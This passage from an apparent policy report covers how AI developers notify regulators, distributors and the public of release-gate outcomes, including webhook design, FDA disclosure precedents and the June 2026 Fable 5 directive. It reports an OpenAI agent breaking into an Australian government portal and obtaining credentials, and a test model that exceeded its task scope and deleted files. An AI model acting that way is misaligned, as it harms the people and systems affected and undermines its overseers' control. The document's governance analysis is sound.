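Applied to the six gate outcomes, the European and state rules produce these notices:

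| Outcome | Notice to the EU's AI Office | Notice to the public under state law |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Model Report | Transparency report |
| Approve with conditions | Model Report, including the safeguards | Transparency report, including general conditions on use |
| Restrict | Model Report, once anyone in the EU market can get the model | Transparency report, once outsiders can use the model, including general restrictions |
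| Delay | None | None |
| Block | None | None |
| Withdraw | Probably an updated Model Report | None |

The entry for withdrawals involves some interpretation. If a developer withdraws a model because its risks are no longer acceptable, the justification in the Model Report no longer holds, and Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report. If a developer blocks a release, Measure 4.2 requires it to keep the model off the market but doesn't require it to inform anyone.

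The state summaries on internal use are the closest thing to a notice that a release was blocked. If staff are using a blocked model and the developer has assessed the catastrophic risk of that use, the state should receive a summary, usually within three months. But the developer doesn't have to mention that it considered releasing the model, or that the model failed. If nobody uses the model internally, there may be nothing to summarize.

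In Europe, the AI Office could learn of a blocked release through the report on another model. Measure 7.6 requires an update when, for example, serious incidents or near misses with a similar model materially undermine the case for a model already on the market. If the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed had shown that GPT-6 Astra was also riskier than OpenAI had thought, OpenAI would have had to send the AI Office an update on GPT-6 Astra. A flaw that appeared only in the newer model would not require one. Model Reports also describe how the developer plans to develop a model over the next six months, so officials might notice that a planned version never appeared and ask why.

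US officials who had tested a model under the voluntary framework would notice too if it wasn't released, but the public might never hear of it. California, New York and Illinois also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that blocked a model over such a risk would generally be safe saying nothing, but could be breaking the law if it blamed a shortage of chips.

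New York could probably require more reporting without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the state's AI office consider additional reporting requirements that would facilitate safety and transparency. The act's examples include information after incidents but not notices of blocked releases, so a developer might go to court to challenge a rule that required them.

None of these routes clearly applied to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI hadn't deployed it, so no transparency report was due, and the reported failures came from tests, not a known incident. If employees were using the model, California may have received a confidential summary of the risks. Based on the public facts, OpenAI had no duty under these rules to tell anyone about the block, and its confirmation on September 28 was voluntary.

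## Sending gate outcomes automatically to outside systems

Officials can read a Model Report over several days, but other outsiders may need to act on a gate outcome within minutes. If the developer of Heron 2 withdraws build 4, a cloud company has to stop serving it, a model hub has to stop offering it for download, and business customers have to switch their software to another model. An auditor's system may also collect every outcome to compare with the log later. Software does most of this work, so it makes sense to send outcomes directly to that software.

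The usual tool is a webhook, which automatically sends a message to an address the recipient has registered whenever a particular event happens. Some of the software around AI models already produces suitable events. In the scheme by Ojewale and colleagues, model registries and deployment tools report events such as RolloutChanged, a change in how many users receive a model. Amazon's SageMaker registry, a catalog of a customer's trained models, marks each version as pending, approved or rejected, and a change of status can trigger other software. Those three labels don't cover restrictions or conditions, so a developer would have to send these separately.

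### One delivery

Suppose R. Osei approves build 4 at 11:05 on April 7, and the developer has to notify a cloud distributor. The gate's software first creates an event. Most of the fields below come from CloudEvents, an open format for describing events.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| specversion | 1.0 | Version of the CloudEvents format |
| id | outcome-44 | Identifies this event |
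| source | /heron/release-gate | System that created the event |
| type | gate.approved-with-conditions | Kind of event |
| time | April 7, 2026, 11:05 | When Osei decided |
| sequence | 0007 | Place among the messages to this recipient |
| data | Hashes of build 4, permitted users, conditions | The content |

The software then signs the message. Most webhooks use a secret that only the sender and the recipient know. The sender runs the secret and the message through a hash function and attaches the result as a signature. The recipient repeats the calculation with its own copy of the secret. If the results match, the message came from someone who knows the secret, and nobody changed it on the way. GitHub, a site where developers store and release software, uses this method with SHA-256 as the hash function, as its *Validating webhook deliveries* describes.

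The distributor's server should check the signature, save the message and reply at once with a code that means "received". GitHub's hosted service waits 10 seconds for this reply, according to GitHub's *Handling failed webhook deliveries*. The limit is 30 seconds in a version that companies run on their own servers. GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* suggests queueing messages and processing them after replying, so the reply shows only that the server has the message, not that anyone has acted on it.

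If no reply comes, the sender can try again. *What happens when a webhook fails* gives the retry schedule used by Svix, which sells webhook software. Svix waits about 5 seconds, 5 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours and 5 hours between attempts, and then 10 hours twice. The eighth and last attempt comes about 27½ hours after the first. If the distributor's server fails at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody repairs it until Monday, a message sent that evening will not get through.

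There is no standard schedule for retrying failed notifications. Microsoft's Event Grid stops retrying by default after 30 attempts or 24 hours, according to the developer documentation of 1Touchpoint, a company that uses it. For a withdrawal, a developer should keep trying until the recipient confirms, and have someone phone if there is no reply within an hour.

### Forged and repeated messages

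Anyone who learns the distributor's address can send it a false message. A forged approval could put a blocked model into use, and a forged withdrawal could take a working product offline. Checking the signature prevents both, as long as no outsider has the secret used to create it. If the secret leaks, the developer has to replace it without cutting off recipients who still have the old one. *Event payload and headers*, documentation from the training-software company 360Learning, describes doing this by attaching several signatures to a message while the secret is being replaced.

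GitHub also warns recipients not to compare signatures with an ordinary "equals" operation. Such a comparison may stop at the first wrong character, so an attacker who measures the response time can work out how many characters were right.

Shared secrets are less useful as evidence, because the distributor knows the secret too and could have written the message itself. If it served the blocked build 3 and then produced a signed "approval", a court couldn't tell from the signature whether the developer or the distributor had made it. Only the developer could produce a digital signature with its private key, like the ones that protect the log, so messages about gate outcomes should carry one even if the webhook system also uses a shared secret.

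An attacker can also record a genuine message and send it again, which is called a replay. An approval from April would still have a valid signature in July, after the developer had withdrawn the model. GitHub gives each delivery a unique identifier so that recipients can ignore repeats. But it calculates the signature from the body of the message and sends the identifier in a header, so someone who captured a message could attach a new identifier and the signature would still be valid.

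*Standard Webhooks*, a set of shared conventions, closes this gap. Willison (2023), in *Standard Webhooks 1.0.0*, calls it a loose specification by a committee that includes representatives of Zapier and Twilio, which connect other companies' software. Google uses Standard Webhooks signatures for the Gemini API, which lets customers' software call Google's models. In sample code from nestarc, a collection of software packages, the sender signs the identifier, a timestamp and the body together, and the recipient rejects any message whose timestamp is more than five minutes off.

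The timestamp has to give the time of the attempt, as 360Learning's does. If it gave the time of Osei's decision, a recipient would reject every retry after the first few minutes as a replay. The decision time belongs in its own field.

Many duplicates are accidental. A server may save a message but reply too late, so the sender records a failure and sends the message again. The CloudEvents rules, which Microsoft's cloud service Azure repeats in its documentation, let recipients treat two events with the same source and identifier as duplicates. The rules allow but don't require a sender to keep the same identifier when it resends an event, so a developer should promise to keep it.

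Careful wording also makes duplicate messages less harmful. A recipient that processes "extend the approval by 90 days" twice will extend the approval by 180 days, while "approved until July 6" has the same effect however many times it arrives.

### Messages in the wrong order

Retries can deliver an old message after a newer one. Suppose the developer approves build 4 for a new group of customers at 9:00, while the distributor's server is down. On Svix's schedule, attempts at 9:00 and 9:05 fail. The server recovers at 9:10. At 9:20 the developer discovers a serious fault and withdraws the build, and the withdrawal message arrives immediately. At 9:35 the retry of the approval arrives, with a valid signature, a fresh timestamp and an identifier that the distributor hasn't seen before. If the distributor acts on whichever message arrived last, it will switch the withdrawn build back on.

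Sequence numbers prevent a distributor from acting on an approval that arrives after its withdrawal. If the approval is number 7 and the withdrawal is number 8, the distributor records that it has processed 8 and ignores 7. CloudEvents has an optional extension for sequence numbers, but it treats them as text, so "10" sorts before "9". Adding leading zeros ("0009", "0010") solves the problem.

Consecutive numbers also let a distributor detect a missing message, such as when it gets message 8 but not message 7. The distributor should still carry out a block or withdrawal at once, but it should wait for the missing message before acting on an approval, because that message might contain a restriction.

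The developer should number its messages separately for each recipient. With one sequence for everybody, a customer who got messages 12 and 15 couldn't tell whether 13 and 14 were lost or had gone to someone else. If they had gone to someone else, the customer would also have learned of two messages it wasn't supposed to see.

### Leaked and wrong addresses

GitHub advises against putting passwords or keys in a webhook address, since this can accidentally expose them. If the address contains no secrets and the recipient checks signatures, a leaked address is mostly a nuisance, because strangers can send false messages that the server has to spend time rejecting.

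A wrong address is worse, because the developer might send confidential outcomes to a stranger. Microsoft's *Webhook event delivery* describes a handshake before any events are sent, in which the receiving server must return a header that permits messages from that sender. This stops people from signing up a server whose owner doesn't want the messages, but it doesn't show who the owner is. If a customer goes out of business and somebody else buys its lapsed domain name, the new owner's server can also pass the handshake. The developer should confirm each address with a named person, and again every few months.

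Someone could also make the message server contact internal machines by registering an address inside the developer's own network. Willison lists this attack, server-side request forgery, among the less obvious problems that *Standard Webhooks* covers. At a minimum, the message server should reject internal addresses and have no access to the model's weights or the gate's rules.

### Messages that disappear

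GitHub doesn't automatically resend failed messages or alert anyone to the failure, according to Hookdeck's *Guide to GitHub Webhooks Features and Best Practices*. GitHub's *About webhook delivery failures* suggests running a script on a schedule to find failed deliveries and resend them. That script depends on the interface that lists the deliveries, which can also fail. During an outage in March 2026, an average of 0.57% of requests to that interface failed, with a peak of about 2.73%, according to GitHub's *Incident with Webhooks* (2026). At those low rates, an hourly script that failed once would probably succeed on its next run.

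The sender can't detect every loss, because a server may confirm a message and then crash before anyone acts on it. Recipients therefore need a way to catch up. Occtoo, a data company, lets a customer's software resume a stream of events without gaps by giving the last sequence number it has. A developer could offer the same for gate outcomes. It could also send every recipient a short message each hour with the latest sequence number, even when nothing has happened. A recipient that hears nothing for two hours then knows the connection is broken.

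The surest remedy for a lost withdrawal notice is to make permissions expire quickly. Suppose the distributor's permission to serve build 4 lasts 24 hours, and the developer renews it every day for as long as the approval in record 44 stands. If the developer withdraws the approval, it also stops renewing the permission, so the distributor will stop serving the model within a day even if the notice never arrives. But if the developer's renewal system fails for more than a day, all customers lose a model that has nothing wrong with it. A short permission therefore suits a model that can delete customers' files, while one that only chats can have a longer permission.

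### What each kind of message reveals

Nordic APIs' *Creating industry standard webhooks with standard webhooks* explains that webhook messages can be full, containing everything the recipient needs, or thin, containing only an update. Google's Gemini API sends thin messages. For example, when a batch of requests finishes, it sends a notice with the batch's identifier, which the customer's software can use to fetch the results.

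Ojewale and colleagues propose a minimal message, called a signed pointer, for companies that don't want to share their logs. It contains the log's storage location, the identifiers of the log and the entry, and a few fields that are safe to share, such as the model version and file hashes. An auditor can check that the reference is genuine and see which model it concerns, but has to request the record itself.

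The table applies the three options to the block on Heron 2's build 3 in March.

| Message | Example | What it reveals | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | "Build 3: blocked, March 9" | The developer proposed to release this build, and the gate stopped it | The reasons |
| Outcome with reasons | "Blocked: 31 overruns in 2,000 tasks; 6 deleted files" | Also what is wrong with the model, and how the developer tests for it | Dissent, the decider's name and other details |
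| Signed pointer | Location, log and entry identifiers, hash of build 3 | A record about this build exists | The outcome and the reasons, until the developer grants access |

The outcome alone is enough for a distributor that only has to keep a model switched off. If the outcome is a restriction or an approval with conditions, the message must also list the permitted users and the full conditions so that the distributor can follow them. Reasons help customers who need to know whether an older build they already use has the same fault. But the developer can't take back reasons it has sent, and copies will remain in the recipient's queues and backups.

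With a pointer, the developer can decide on each request separately and log who read what. But the same control lets the developer refuse a request or take weeks to answer it, and the requests show it which records an auditor is investigating. An auditor should therefore have a standing right to open the records, because without that right the pointer shows little more than that a record exists.

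Pointers can also reveal more than the developer intends. If the identifier is "41", the recipient can guess that there were 40 earlier entries, so random identifiers are better. If the developer sends pointers only when it blocks a model, the recipient can infer a block from any pointer, so the developer should send one for every outcome, in the same form. The pointer should also include a hash of the record, so that the developer can't rewrite the record unnoticed between sending the message and answering a request for it.

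### When a release should wait for its recipients

A developer might decide to hold a release until every recipient has confirmed the message. If there are five recipients and each is independently available 99% of the time, the chance that all five are available at a given moment is

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951,

or about 95%. Roughly one launch in 20 would then have to wait for somebody's server. With 20 recipients the chance falls to about 82%. If the developer requires confirmation from any four of the five, it rises to 99.9%.

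The independence assumption matters. If all five recipients use the same cloud company and always fail together, all five are available 99% of the time, so requiring only four confirmations gains nothing.

Most outages are short, so the bigger problem is that any recipient can deliberately block the launch. A cloud company that sells a rival model could delay it by leaving its server unresponsive.

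A release should wait only for recipients that have to do something before the release is safe. For instance, a distributor may need the list of permitted accounts before it serves build 4. Other distributors can still start when they are ready. Auditors and customers can get their messages from the queue whenever their servers are available. Notices to regulators follow their own legal deadlines.

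GitHub has a feature that could hold a release in this way. *Creating custom deployment protection rules* explains that when a deployment reaches a protected stage, GitHub sends a webhook to an outside service, which answers "approved" or "rejected". The service can also post up to ten short status reports, such as "distributor has the account list". *Configuring custom deployment protection rules* adds that the deployment fails if no answer comes within 30 days.

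That is a safe default, but 30 days is a long time for a launch. A developer could set a shorter limit, after which Osei would have to decide whether to grant a waiver. The feature is still a preview that GitHub may change. It also controls only deployments that go through GitHub, so an engineer who copies the weights to a server another way will not trigger it.

A block should take effect without waiting for recipients to confirm it, because the proposed users don't have the model yet and recipients don't need to do anything to keep it from them. A withdrawal does require recipients to act, but the developer should switch off its own servers first, and each recipient should act as soon as it is notified. If a withdrawal had to wait for all five confirmations, there would be a 5% chance that a dangerous model stayed in use because a server, perhaps an auditor's, was offline.

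A sudden withdrawal can hurt people too, for example if a hospital relies on the model. In that case, the developer may want to give certain customers a few days to switch. Somebody should make that decision deliberately and record it, so that who gets extra time doesn't depend on whose server is down.

### OpenAI's notice to Australia

A notice can arrive without anyone reading it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI's notice to the agency concerned an incident rather than a gate outcome, but a notice of a withdrawal could go astray in the same way. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents a minister released to parliament.

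| September 2026, Australian eastern time | What happened | Time since the email |
|---|---|---|
| 10th, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public | – |
| 11th, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff found the email in a daily check | 35½ hours |
| 15th, 5:26 p.m. | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, heard of the breach | 5½ days |
| 15th, 6:00 p.m. | Services Australia took the portal offline | 5½ days |
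| 19th | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it | 9 days |

A delivery log would have recorded a successful delivery on September 10. But the inbox gets a lot of spam, and staff check it only once a day, according to Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service. Qubit's *„Üdv, az OpenAI biztonsági csapata* (2026), a Hungarian news report that draws on Guardian Australia, relays her remarks and says the email was five paragraphs long and ended "Best, OpenAI Security Team", with no person's name.

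The channel accounts for only a small part of the delay. OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the break-in. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12, about 55 days after the break-in, and the email followed 29 days later. A better address would have saved about a day and a half. An automatic message on August 12 could have saved four weeks, though a company might reasonably want a person to check a message to a foreign government before sending it. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged it should have done more to notify Australia promptly.

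After reading the email, the agency's staff still needed until September 15 to confirm the weakness in the portal, and then rated the impact as low. A digital signature would have shown them who sent the message, but they would have had to examine the portal anyway. On September 18 a member of Gallagher's staff asked whether OpenAI would report the breach publicly. A notice can avoid that uncertainty by giving the sender's planned publication date.

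Notices may need correcting as well. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. According to Qubit, OpenAI later said publicly that the agent had obtained some credentials. A correction should include the original message's identifier and go to everyone who received that message, or some recipients will keep relying on the first version.

For gate outcomes, developers and governments can arrange most of this in advance. They can agree on an address that somebody monitors day and night, name a duty officer on each side, and send a test message every few months. For an urgent withdrawal, the developer should count the notice as received only when a person has confirmed it, and should phone if nobody does within, say, two hours. OpenAI had a team in Australia that could have made such a call. The Signals Directorate contacted that team on September 16,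 six days after the email.

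## Whether to tell outsiders that a release was blocked

OpenAI apparently had no duty to tell anyone that it had blocked GPT-6.1 Astra. Lawmakers could create such a duty for later models. Whether they should do so depends on what outsiders would do with the news and how the duty would affect developers' behavior.

### The case for notice

The argument for telling outsiders about a blocked release has four premises: a block reveals a hazard, other developers may soon face the same hazard, outsiders can act on the news, and they won't hear it any other way.

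Whether a block reveals a hazard depends on why the model failed. It reveals one if the model deletes customers' files, for example, but not if somebody misconfigured a test or a safety report is unfinished.

Other developers will plausibly face the same hazard, because they train similar models with similar methods. OpenAI described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope, and any company that rewards a model for not giving up could run into it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the same argument about medicines, saying in a statement quoted in RAPS's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters* that companies repeat each other's mistakes because nobody shares the lessons of rejected applications. But some flaws come from one company's data or a bug in its code, and a warning about those would waste other people's time.

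How outsiders can use news of a blocked release depends on who they are. Another developer can add a test for the fault. An official can check whether government agencies use an earlier version with the same fault, and a customer who has that version can limit what it can access. Most people can do nothing about a model they can't use, although voters and legislators might want to know whether release gates ever block a model. The fact that some outsiders can act on the news is therefore a stronger reason to tell a few specific recipients than to issue a press release.

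The claim that outsiders won't otherwise learn of a block is hard to test for AI, because nobody outside the companies knows how many releases have been blocked. Researchers have been able to make this count for medicines. The public heard about the GPT-6.1 Astra case after a newspaper reported it.

### Evidence from rejected drugs

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter that explains why. For decades the agency treated these letters as confidential, so the public had to rely on what companies chose to announce.

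*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015, in the medical journal BMJ) compared 61 such letters from August 2008 to June 2013 with the companies' press releases. The researchers could read the letters because they worked for the FDA, as Gaffney (2015) noted in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*. They divided each letter and press release into statements, sorted these into 64 topics, and checked which statements matched.

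| In the FDA's letters | Number | Companies' press releases mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting higher death rates in treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

For 11 of the 61 letters, the company issued no press release, and for another 13 it issued one that matched nothing in the letter. A low match rate is partly to be expected because a press release is much shorter than a letter, but leaving out the deaths is harder to excuse.

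The letters also suggest that rejections usually reveal something substantial. Only 13% of them cited neither safety nor efficacy problems.

Companies disclose even less about refuse-to-file letters, which the FDA sends earlier in the process if an application is too incomplete to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, studied 103 of these letters from 2008 to 2017. Companies disclosed the existence of 16 and published none in full. By contrast, they announce about 88% of the new drug applications they submit. AI developers have much the same reasons to announce a launch but not disclose that a release was blocked.

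FDA staff wrote both studies, and an FDA task force had proposed in 2010 that the letters be published, so the researchers weren't neutral about disclosure. But the counts are simple, and only a very large bias would reverse the findings.

In July 2025 the FDA began publishing the letters itself, starting with more than 200. That September it posted another 89 and promised to release new ones promptly, with company names but without trade secrets or confidential commercial information. In April 2026 the agency paused publication after a law firm, Covington & Burling, filed a petition on behalf of an unnamed drug company. It confirmed the pause in July and posted 14 more letters within days, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause* (2026). On October 2 the FDA repeated its commitment to openness in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory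 Science Stronger* (2026). By November 12 it appeared to have paused the disclosures again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

Publication may have made companies more candid. In February 2026, Disc Medicine released its rejection letter together with its announcement of the rejection. In *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, stock analyst Ritu Baral told BioSpace that companies seem to be giving more detail, but that she had not seen a formal analysis. This remains an impression until somebody repeats the 2015 study on recent letters.

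The analogy with AI fails mainly because an outside agency rejects drugs, while a developer blocks its own models. A drug company can't avoid a rejection by skipping the required trials, but a developer can avoid a block by testing less, so the drug studies can't show whether requiring developers to report blocks would lead them to test less. With AI, there is also no regulator's letter to compare with the developer's announcement. Disclosing the details of a block is also more dangerous than disclosing a drug's death rate, because the details could help someone build a weapon.

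A notice that a model was blocked can also be out of date within a month. The developer of Heron 2 went from a block to an approval in 29 days, whereas companies that resubmitted a refused drug application took a median of 182 days. On the other hand, notices about models would take less work to publish than the FDA's letters. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wrote that he dropped the idea of publishing letters because of the staff needed to redact them, not because the industry objected, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. The FDA deals with hundreds of applications a year, but a release gate makes only a handful of decisions per model.

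### Attackers, rivals and false alarms

Announcing that a release was blocked can help attackers. If a developer says it stopped a model because of its skill with pathogens, thieves learn which weights are worth stealing, and other groups learn that the skill is achievable. The usual solution is to disclose the outcome without the details, as a developer might do for a distributor. This helps, but if the company has already described its next model as a breakthrough in hacking, attackers will learn a good deal even from "blocked on safety grounds."

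Rivals also benefit, because they learn that a competitor will have nothing new to sell for a while, and perhaps how to avoid the same failure. In its petition, the drug company complained that one published letter, to Immedica Pharma, gave competitors a "roadmap" to approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026). But when the failure is a safety hazard, helping rivals avoid it is part of the purpose of the notice. If a rival learns how to stop its model from deleting files, the rival's customers are safer. The developer that found the problem does lose an advantage it paid for, so it is reasonable to let it describe the hazard and the test but leave out its training methods and launch plans.

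The existence of a model can be a secret. FDA rules treat the existence of an unannounced drug application as confidential. Elizabeth Jungman, a former chief of staff at the agency, said in June 2026 that publishing certain letters was "just not legal" for that reason. A law on AI notices would have to settle from the start whether a notice may reveal that an unannounced model exists.

Another objection is that many blocks are false alarms. Suppose that 5 of every 100 candidates are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of those but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. On average, it will block 4.5 dangerous candidates and 9.5 safe ones, so only about a third of the blocked candidates will be dangerous. Outsiders who keep getting notices that are mostly false alarms will soon stop reading them.

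A developer can reduce this problem by stating how sure it is, for example by writing "failed once, retest due on Friday" or "failed three times, cause unknown". Other developers can also learn from a false alarm, because they may use the same faulty test. A block that ends in an approval isn't always a false alarm, since the developer may have fixed the problem in the meantime. In the study by Chahal and colleagues, companies resubmitted 53 of 98 refused applications, and the FDA had approved 38 of those by the end of the study. The companies had usually spent months dealing with the agency's objections before resubmitting. Four other applicants insisted on a full review of their applications as they stood, and the FDA approved none of them.

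### When a duty to report blocks discourages testing

A developer decides how hard to look for faults, and a duty to report blocked releases adds to the burden of finding one. Whether this changes how hard the developer looks depends on how large the added burden is compared with the benefit of finding faults.

Suppose Heron 2's build 4 has passed its 14 tests and the developer is considering a fifteenth. There is a 10% chance that the build has a serious fault the other tests missed. The extra test costs $1 million and, for simplicity, always finds the fault if there is one. If the test finds the fault, the developer will block the build and repair it, losing $20 million in delayed sales. If the developer skips the test and the fault reaches customers, it will pay $50 million in refunds and claims.

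Without any duty to report, the test is worth running. It costs $1 million plus a 10% chance of losing $20 million, or $3 million on average. Skipping it carries a 10% chance of losing $50 million, or $5 million on average.

Suppose the developer must publicly report only blocks, and each report costs it $30 million in bad press and lost customers. Another rule would make it report every submission, whatever the outcome. In the last row of the table, the developer also lists the tests it ran, and we assume that leaving out the fifteenth would cost it $2 million in awkward questions.

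| What the developer must report | Average cost if it runs the test ($ million) | Average cost if it skips the test ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 10% × 20 = 3 | 10% × 50 = 5 | Run it |
| Blocks only | 1 + 10% × (20 + 30) = 6 | 5 | Skip it |
| Every submission, outcome only | 6 | 5 | Skip it |
| Every submission, with a list of tests | 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Run it |

A duty to report only blocked releases can therefore make a model more dangerous. The developer saves money by not looking for the fault, and one time in ten the fault reaches customers.

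Reporting every submission doesn't solve this on its own, because an approval after 14 tests looks the same as an approval after 15. The list of tests changes the developer's choice by making the missing test visible. Reporting every submission could also reduce the bad press from a block. If recipients saw dozens of routine submissions and a fair share were blocked, a block might cost the developer $10 million rather than $30 million. Running the test would then cost $4 million on average, and the developer would run it even without a list.

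In general, let *p* be the chance of a fault, *c* the cost of the test, *D* the cost of delay, *L* the cost if the fault reaches customers, *N* the cost of a notice, and *S* the cost of visibly skipping the test. The developer runs the test if

c + p(D + N) < pL + S.

With these numbers, the developer stops testing once a notice costs more than $20 million if there is no list of tests. The list raises that threshold to $40 million.

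Under a rule that covers only blocks, the developer has a third option, which is to run the test and call the result a delay. The developer still finds the fault, but nobody outside hears of it, and the average cost is $3 million, the same as with no rule. If the developer must report every submission, it gains much less by relabeling, because recipients can see that the submission is still open and ask about it. Reporting every submission works only under the earlier definition of a submission, which doesn't let teams choose when it begins.

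Recipients of a list of tests will ask about a missing test only if they know it exists. The list therefore works for standard tests that every developer runs, but nobody would notice if a company left out a new test that it alone had invented. A low cost per notice keeps the developer running that test, which is a good reason to keep notices confidential. If telling a regulator in confidence costs $5 million, running the test costs $3.5 million on average, and the developer runs it whether or not anyone can see a list.

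These amounts are invented, and there are no measurements of how AI developers respond to reporting rules. Developers also test for reasons other than money. But the example shows which quantities matter, and that a rule requiring developers to report only blocked releases gives them the wrong incentive whenever bad publicity costs them enough.

### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5

Developers may also fear that officials who hear of a problem will overreact. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, three days after the company launched one of them to the public. That model had been approved for release, not blocked, but the case is the clearest example so far of how officials may respond when they learn of a flaw.

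Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use, but added safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had taken part in thousands of hours of attacks on those safeguards before the launch. None had found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that worked broadly.

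At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The company switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The directive was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

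The warning seems to have come from Amazon. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites a single unnamed source who said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised concerns with senior officials that week. The government later said that a "trusted partner" had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon did not confirm any such talks. It said that governments often ask for its views on security risks and that it doesn't share the details, according to *Amazon*, a Greek news report from Insider.gr.

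People involved disagree about whether the order was justified. Anthropic said the directive gave no specifics. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California fellow, called the order "not well thought-out" because it even barred Canadian and British employees from research. Reuters reported that some experts who favor export controls on advanced AI found the order puzzling for similar reasons.

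These accounts are partly compatible. The flaw could have been minor, as Anthropic said, and Amodei could also have declined to withdraw the model over it. Outsiders can't judge how serious the jailbreak was because neither the government nor Anthropic has published enough to reproduce it.

The government eased some restrictions on Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) and *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) also reported the reversal. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks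 and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither side explained what had changed technically.

Opponents of notifying outsiders can fairly cite this case. Officials used a legal tool that wasn't designed for the purpose to take two products away from everyone for more than two weeks. The effects also reached OpenAI, which had nothing to do with the flaw. An official had told The Information, a technology news site, that similar limits on other companies were unlikely, but within two weeks OpenAI was restricting its new GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. A developer that reads this history might well decide not to tell outsiders about the next release it blocks.

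But keeping quiet would not have protected Anthropic, since officials heard about the flaw from someone else. A developer that informs officials first can at least add context, such as a comparison with other public models. On Sacks's account, the two sides had already talked and disagreed about what to do, so more context might not have helped. If so, they lacked a procedure for settling the disagreement.

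Officials also have less reason to hurry when a release is blocked. In June, people outside Anthropic were using Fable 5, and each day officials waited exposed more of them to whatever risk there was. Nobody outside the company can use a blocked model, so an order to keep it off the market takes nothing away from customers. But officials could still interrupt research or staff use, as the June directive did for Anthropic's foreign employees.

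According to Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says the process should be transparent, set out in law, and based on technical facts. A law that requires notices could include such a process. For example, it could require officials to state their concern in writing, attach the evidence, and give the developer five working days to reply unless the danger is immediate.

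The case also shows a limit of testing before release. US officials had helped test the safeguards, but they still learned of the flaw from another source within three days of the launch. Whatever the rule on disclosing blocked releases, governments and developers need an agreed channel for reporting what third parties find after launch.

### Telling investors

If a developer's shares trade publicly, its investors are outsiders with their own legal rights. Google's parent company and Meta have long been listed, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, while OpenAI is still private.

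In US law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company (*Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, 1988). If Heron 2 brought in most of its developer's revenue, and the developer had told investors to expect the new version in March, the March 9 block would probably be material. If Heron 2 were one of 30 products and the repair would take a month, it probably wouldn't be.

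A company doesn't have to disclose a fact just because it is material. The Supreme Court said in the same decision that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. US rules list events that a company must report within four business days, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, but a blocked release is not on the list. The company may still have to disclose the block in its next quarterly report if the block is likely to affect revenue.

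The company's other statements limit how long it can stay silent about a block. Once the gate has blocked Heron 2, the developer can't keep telling investors that the launch is on schedule, or say that it is adding "final polish" if the real reason for the delay is that the model deleted files. A half-truth like that can mislead investors even when silence would not. Executives who know about a material block must not trade the company's shares until the public knows too. The ban on misleading investors also covers private companies that sell shares, so OpenAI has to be careful what it says when it raises money.

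Under Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), a listed company that deliberately gives material information to stock analysts, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it must tell the public at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must tell the public within 24 hours of a senior official learning of the mistake, or by the time trading next opens in New York, whichever is later.

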